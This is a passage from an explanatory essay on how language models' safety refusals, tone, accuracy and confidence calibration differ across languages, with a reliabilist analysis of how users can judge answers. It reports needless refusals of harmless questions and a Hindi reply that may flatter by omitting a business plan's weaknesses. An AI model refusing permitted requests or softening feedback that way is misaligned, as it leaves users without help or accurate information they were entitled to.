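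The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *a* measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. Suppose *a* is 1, the model's safety is 3 in both English and Swahili, and the request has a difficulty of 0 in English. The probability of a safe reply in English is 95%. If the general difficulty of Swahili is 0.5, the probability in Swahili is 92%. If this request also has an extra difficulty of 2 in Swahili, the probability falls to 62%. An average over all requests would show only part of that drop.

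Extra difficulty occurred mainly in lower-resource languages and in requests about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, but a few severe mistranslations produced some of the largest outliers. Native speakers also found well-translated requests whose concepts did not fit the local culture. The African study found no consistent effect of adapting requests to the local culture. In Qwen 2.5, for example, adapted requests in Hausa activated the English refusal signal less than literal translations did, while those in Amharic activated it more.

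### Needless refusals

RefusEU contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure needless refusals, and the preferred response in its training data is always a refusal. The nearly unchanged Global MMLU scores suggest that the retrained models could still answer ordinary questions. These scores don't show how the models handle harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about an overdose.

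In Aziz and colleagues' comparison of steering methods, the method that scored 6.8 did so badly because it also refused many harmless requests. In daily use, people with few other sources of information in their language may encounter needless refusals more often than dangerous answers, since most people never ask for help with a crime.

### Safety research and system cards

Until recently, few researchers looked for any of these problems. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading organization for language research. They discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety, leaving roughly 220, of which 169 covered only English and 49 covered another language or several languages. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. About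 half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

Yong and colleagues describe the gap as widening because English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But both groups grew, and the share of papers that went beyond English rose slightly, from 19% across 2020–2022 to 23% in 2024. The survey covers only one family of conferences and only papers whose abstracts contain "safe" or "safety". It predates the 2026 studies of African and European languages.

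Yong and colleagues found a similar gap in developers' reports. Of the 24 leading chatbot models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and testing.

Even when developers test many languages, an average can hide a low score in one of them, as it can on Global MMLU. Yong and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier test in ten languages and compared each model's average harmlessness score with its lowest. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 compared with 82.2), but it scored only 62.6 in Bengali, its lowest result, while PaLM 2 never scored below 70.1. Vicuna, an open-weight model, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. All three models are long out of date.

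OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety evaluation and refused fewer harmless requests. Its main results on harmful requests are grouped by type of harm, so they do not show how well Astra's refusals work in a particular language, such as Hausa.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards used in its products, such as classifiers that detect harmful requests. Most of the academic studies also tested models without such safeguards, so their failure rates may overstate the risk from a finished product. How much the safeguards reduce that risk outside English depends on how well the classifiers work in the language being used.

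### Claude's tone in 20 languages

Language also affects behavior that refusal tests can't measure. *Claude’s values across models and languages* (Kearney, Zhang et al., Anthropic, July 2026) notes that Anthropic's system cards already find differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests. The study itself examines the values Claude expresses in ordinary conversations, such as encouragement, accuracy or caution.

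The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly across three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude then labeled which of 339 values appeared in each conversation. A statistical method reduced these labels to four axes by grouping values that tend to appear together. The axes contrast warmth with rigor, deference with caution, depth with brevity, and candor about uncertainty with a focus on getting the task done.

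Claude's warmth and rigor varied most between languages. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humor and praised the user's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. Its balance between deference and caution varied less, with the most deference in Arabic and the most caution in English. The sample consisted of subjective tasks, so this difference in caution is only weak evidence of whether Claude refuses fewer harmful requests in Arabic.

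People who write in Hindi may ask for different things than people who write in Russian, so the researchers adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Even with these adjustments, the conversations aren't equivalent as they would be in a parallel test. Claude also did the labeling, and it may label a conventional polite phrase in Hindi as warmth. The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

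Anthropic does not know what causes the differences or how many of them it should remove. The amount and type of training text vary by language, and so do expectations about politeness. The company gives the example of two people who ask in Hindi and Russian for feedback on the same business plan and get different impressions of its quality. If both replies mention the same weaknesses, the difference may only be in politeness. If the Hindi reply omits some, that user has less reason to fix the plan before investing in it.

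## Judging an answer by the language it was given in

A Hausa speaker who asks a model about a medicine can learn from published tests, at best, how often the model is right about some broad kind of question. To use that rate to judge the one answer she got, she has to decide what kind of question she asked. Philosophers have argued about a very similar decision for decades.

### Reliabilism and the generality problem

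Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually leads to true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman counted ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning as reliable, and wishful thinking and guesswork as unreliable. To count as reliable, a process must produce true beliefs well over half the time, but the exact threshold is vague.

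The theory suits language models because it doesn't require the user to understand how the model works. Believing a model's answers is a process for forming beliefs, and tests can measure how often those beliefs are true. But the measured rate depends on how one describes the process.

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through a window and believes that there is one near the house. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and Smith's belief belongs to countless types. It came from vision, which is fairly reliable, and from recognizing a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. It also came from identifying a tree behind a solid obstacle, in this case a window pane, which is usually unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type counts,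 their theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

A model's answer raises the same problem. The figures in this table are invented.

| Description of the process | Share of true answers |
|---|---|
| Believing this model | 88% |
| Believing this model in Hausa | 74% |
| Believing this model in Hausa on medicine | 61% |
| Believing this model in Hausa on doses for infants | Nobody has measured it |

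All four descriptions fit the same answer, but a user who relies on the first will trust the answer much more than one who relies on the third.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must choose the type of process by a general rule, rather than picking a convenient type for each case. It must give plausible verdicts. And it must base those verdicts on the reliability of the process, without a hidden judgment about whether the person had good evidence. They think the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak" and reject reliabilism. But switching to a rival theory may not avoid the problem, because the philosopher Bishop argues that some version of it affects every plausible theory of justification. For example, someone who says that beliefs need good evidence still has to decide whether an English test score is good evidence about an answer in Hausa.

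### Should language count?

David Armstrong, one of Goldman's predecessors, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. If a thermometer has been checked against a reference only between 0 and 100 °C, a reading of 300 °C may be correct, but the check gives no reason to think so, and the display looks just as sharp. Similarly, a model's English test score gives little or no reason to trust its answer in Hausa, and readers can't judge the answer's reliability by how fluent the Hausa is.

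The reason for treating language as part of the process is that it makes a large, measurable difference. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open-weight decision models in English and 13 other languages. Developers train decision models to give a probability for each of several options so that software can act on the probabilities, for example by blocking a harmful message. Every model was less accurate in each of the other languages than in English. The language accounted for 60% of the variation in the size of the loss. The base model, the general-purpose model each was built from, accounted for another 34%, mostly because some base models did badly in particular languages. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen 3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. In German, no group lost more than 2.2 points on average.

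Users also always know which language they wrote a question in, even when they are unsure whether it counts as medicine or chemistry.

The main objection is that if language belongs in the description because it affects accuracy, so do subject, dialect and wording. Du and colleagues found almost no loss in sorting texts by topic, but in Tamil the models lost 20 points on knowledge questions and only 4 on reasoning. When the researchers analyzed the results by individual test, the choice of test explained 24% of the variation in accuracy loss, language 13%, and the combination of the two another 35%. A user who considers only the language may therefore trust some answers too little and others too much.

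Narrowing the type too far makes it useless. A type so narrow that it yields only one belief, which happens to be true, would be perfectly reliable, as an overview on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, points out. Lyons (2019) proposes avoiding arbitrary choices by including in the type the full procedure and every parameter that affects how it runs. Language would clearly be one of those parameters, but there would be many others, and nobody has measured a model's accuracy for each combination of them.

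Narrow types also need many questions to measure precisely. If a test spreads 2,000 questions evenly over ten languages, each language gets 200, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Dividing each language into ten subjects leaves 20 questions per group and raises the margin to about 18 points.

A sensible working rule is to keep narrowing the description as long as the accuracy changes enough to affect what the user would do, and to stop when too few test questions remain. By this rule, the description should include the language when a model built on Qwen 3.8 answers in Tamil, but including it adds little when a strong model answers in German. The rule doesn't solve Conee and Feldman's problem, because it makes the right description depend partly on which tests people have published, and publishing a test hardly makes a belief justified. But users can apply it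 to choose an accuracy figure, which is more useful to them than a theory of justification.

### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

A user could also trust only the answers that a model gives with high confidence. This works across languages if confidence falls as much as accuracy does, but in the study by Du and colleagues it fell only about half as much. Outside English, the models' accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower, and their confidence was 1.8 points lower. In Swahili, the drops were 7.3 and 3.9 points.

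The difference matters when software relies on a fixed threshold. Du and colleagues set each model's threshold so that 95% of accepted English answers were correct. With the same thresholds, accepted answers were 90.6% correct in Swahili and 90.0% correct in Tamil, where the error rate was twice that in English.

Other models fail differently. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on academic questions.

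| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2 | 58.8 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Spanish | 52.0 | 46.1 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| German | 44.4 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Japanese | 43.0 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 21.8 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 30.3 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 28.7 |

In German and Japanese, Llama's confidence fell further than its accuracy, so it was underconfident. Part of this must come from the answer format. If the probabilities of the four options added up to 100%, the highest would be at least 25%. Llama's average confidence in Japanese was 24.0%, so some of the probability must have gone to outputs other than the four letters. Zhou and colleagues report that the calibration gap remained under two other scoring methods. Aya Expanse 8B, by contrast, was overconfident in every language, including English,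 with an average confidence of 76.9% although it got fewer than half the questions right.

The last two columns matter more to a user. In English, Llama was 24 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but in Swahili the difference was 4 points. Although Llama's average confidence in Swahili almost matched its accuracy, its confidence in individual answers gave little indication of which ones to believe.

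Ordinary users don't see these probabilities. They can ask the model how sure it is, but the number it states is usually less reliable than the probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven high-resource languages. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated. English had the best calibration overall, though its lead over French was not statistically significant.

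The gap is much larger in African languages. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in English and 16 African languages. The study measures calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence:

calibration error = sum over the groups of (share of answers in the group × difference between the group's accuracy and its average confidence)

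The error in the models' stated confidence was 23.1 points in English and 56.1 in the African languages. Accuracy on the same questions was 71.0% and 36.5%, respectively. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, as its size suggests, stated confidence was about 94% in English and 93% in the African languages, even though the models were right only about half as often in the African languages.

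A model's stated confidence can also be lower in a language where it is more accurate. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged how difficult texts from a children's encyclopedia were to read. It was right more often in French (94.7%) than in English (88.7%), but its stated confidence was higher in English.

Confident wording is no safer a guide to whether an answer is correct. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was confident or doubtful. Speakers of different languages also interpret such wording differently. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language what probability various phrases conveyed. Italian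 and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the most doubtful phrases than speakers of other languages did, and Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to the most confident ones. GPT-5 mini generated the phrases separately in each language, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

Post-training may contribute to the overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them more confident but not more accurate in low-resource languages that the training data did not include.

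### Why recalibration is not enough

Developers can correct a model's confidence separately for each language. With 500 labeled examples per language, Du and colleagues reduced the average calibration error from 4.1 to 2.9 points. Zhou and colleagues instead calculated confidence from a model's earlier layers, chosen separately for each language. This cut Llama's calibration error on academic questions from 22.4 to 6.0 points.

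A perfectly calibrated model can still be no help in choosing which answers to believe. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer but gets 40% right, recalibration lowers every confidence score to 40%. The scores then match the model's accuracy, but they are the same for right and wrong answers.

Grimbly measured this second property, the ability to rank answers, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking would give 50%. When confidence was taken from the models' internal probabilities, the result was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages. Grimbly also measured the share of questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. In the African languages this share was 7.6%, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed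 50.8%. Recalibration cut the calibration error from 43 points to about 5 but left the 7.6% unchanged, because it didn't alter the order of the answers.

The models may rank answers poorly in African languages because the questions are harder for them in those languages, rather than because they are worse at recognizing their own mistakes. They also rank answers badly on the hardest English questions, and a question that is easy in English may be hard for them in Twi. When Grimbly compared English only on questions hard enough to match the African accuracy, the gap almost disappeared. But 54% to 91% of it remained when the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English. Whatever the cause, the models' confidence is just as unhelpful to a Twi speaker. These models are small, and the leading commercial models may do considerably better.

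### Languages without a test

Many languages have no accuracy figure, a situation that closely fits Laurence BonJour's well-known objection to reliabilism. BonJour imagined Norman, a man who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the president is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, which strikes many people as wrong. Similarly, a model that nobody has tested in Wolof could be 95% accurate in Wolof. Users who believed its answers would usually be correct, but they would have no reason to think the model was reliable.

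Goldman's later response is that people keep a mental list of processes with good and bad records, and judge an unfamiliar process by how closely it resembles those on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approved-list reliabilism. For an untested language, this means looking at results in languages with a similar amount of text, the same script or a common ancestor.

Estimating accuracy from similar languages is better than assuming the English score applies, but it can mislead. Du and colleagues found that groups of models with different base models were within 1.7 points of one another in Hindi. The Qwen 3.8 models nevertheless lost an average of 15.4 points in Tamil, and nothing in the Hindi results suggested they would. Results from the previous version didn't suggest it either, since the two models built on Qwen 3.5 lost only 4.6. Similarity is weaker evidence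 for languages than for temperatures just outside a thermometer's range, because languages don't lie on a single scale along which errors grow steadily. Without other evidence, it is safer to assume an accuracy near the bottom of the range for similar languages.

A small test in each language is much better. When Du and colleagues reset the threshold separately for each language, 50 labeled examples were enough to bring accepted answers to 93.7% accuracy, and 200 brought them to 94.7%. However, the models answered fewer questions. Restoring 95% accuracy meant accepting only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

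People, rather than a language model, should write or translate such a test. Du and colleagues gave models the same questions in a human translation and a machine translation, and accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translation but only 6.2 points below with the machine translation. A machine-translated test could therefore make a model look safe in a language it handles badly.

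Researchers can compare a model's answers across languages without any labeled answers. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, translated answers from 30 languages into English and checked how much of their content matched the model's English answer. Asked about Mendel's laws of inheritance, Llama 3 8B wrote 365 words in English and described three laws. In Hindi it wrote the equivalent of 85 words, left out most of the content and contradicted the English version. This method can flag languages that need attention, but it would not penalize a Hindi answer for repeating a mistake in the English one.

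A more experimental option uses the model's internal states. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained a small program to predict from these states whether an answer was correct. A program trained in one language also worked in others, including some with different scripts. If this holds for low-resource languages, a developer could warn users of likely errors in a language that has no test.

### Asking again in another language

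A bilingual user can ask a question in both languages and see whether the answers agree. How strongly agreement suggests a correct answer depends on how the model makes its mistakes. Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 60% in the user's other language. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 48.0% | 55% |
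| Same wrong answer in both | 0.8% | 10% |
| Right only in English | 32.0% | 25% |
| Right only in the other language | 12.0% | 5% |
| Different wrong answers | 7.2% | 5% |

In the first column, an error in one language makes an error in the other no more likely. The model is right in both on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of questions and wrong in both on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. If two wrong answers coincide one time in ten, the same wrong answer appears on 0.8% of questions. Then:

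chance that an agreed answer is right = right in both / (right in both + same wrong answer) = 0.48 / 0.488 ≈ 98%

In the second column, the model is equally accurate in each language, but it tends to make the same errors on the same questions. The chance is now 0.55 / 0.65, or about 85%, which is only five points higher than if we believed the English answer without asking again.

Real models are probably closer to the second column, because the same parameters produce both answers and the training text can repeat one mistake in several languages. Training a model to agree across languages can add to the problem. Asking again helps catch random errors, but the model will repeat a mistake it learned from the training text.

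Evidence also suggests caution about trusting an answer because a model repeats it in the same language. Grimbly had models answer each question ten times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. In the three models that also gave 40 answers per question, no level of agreement brought the error rate in African languages down to the English level. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, tested 11 models on reworded questions in six languages. Models whose answers were more alike tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.39 over all six languages and 0.64 in English. These correlations compare whole models, so they can't show how often an answer is right when a model gives it consistently.

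Disagreement is firmer evidence than agreement, because if a question has only one correct answer, two different answers can't both be right, however the model learned them. In the invented example, the English answer has an 80% chance of being right before the user asks again. If the second answer differs, that chance falls to 71% with shared errors or 63% with independent ones, while the other answer has only a 14% or 23% chance of being right. English is therefore the better choice, unless people have recorded the fact mainly in the other language. In about one disagreement in seven, both answers are wrong, and the user has to look outside the model to find the right one.
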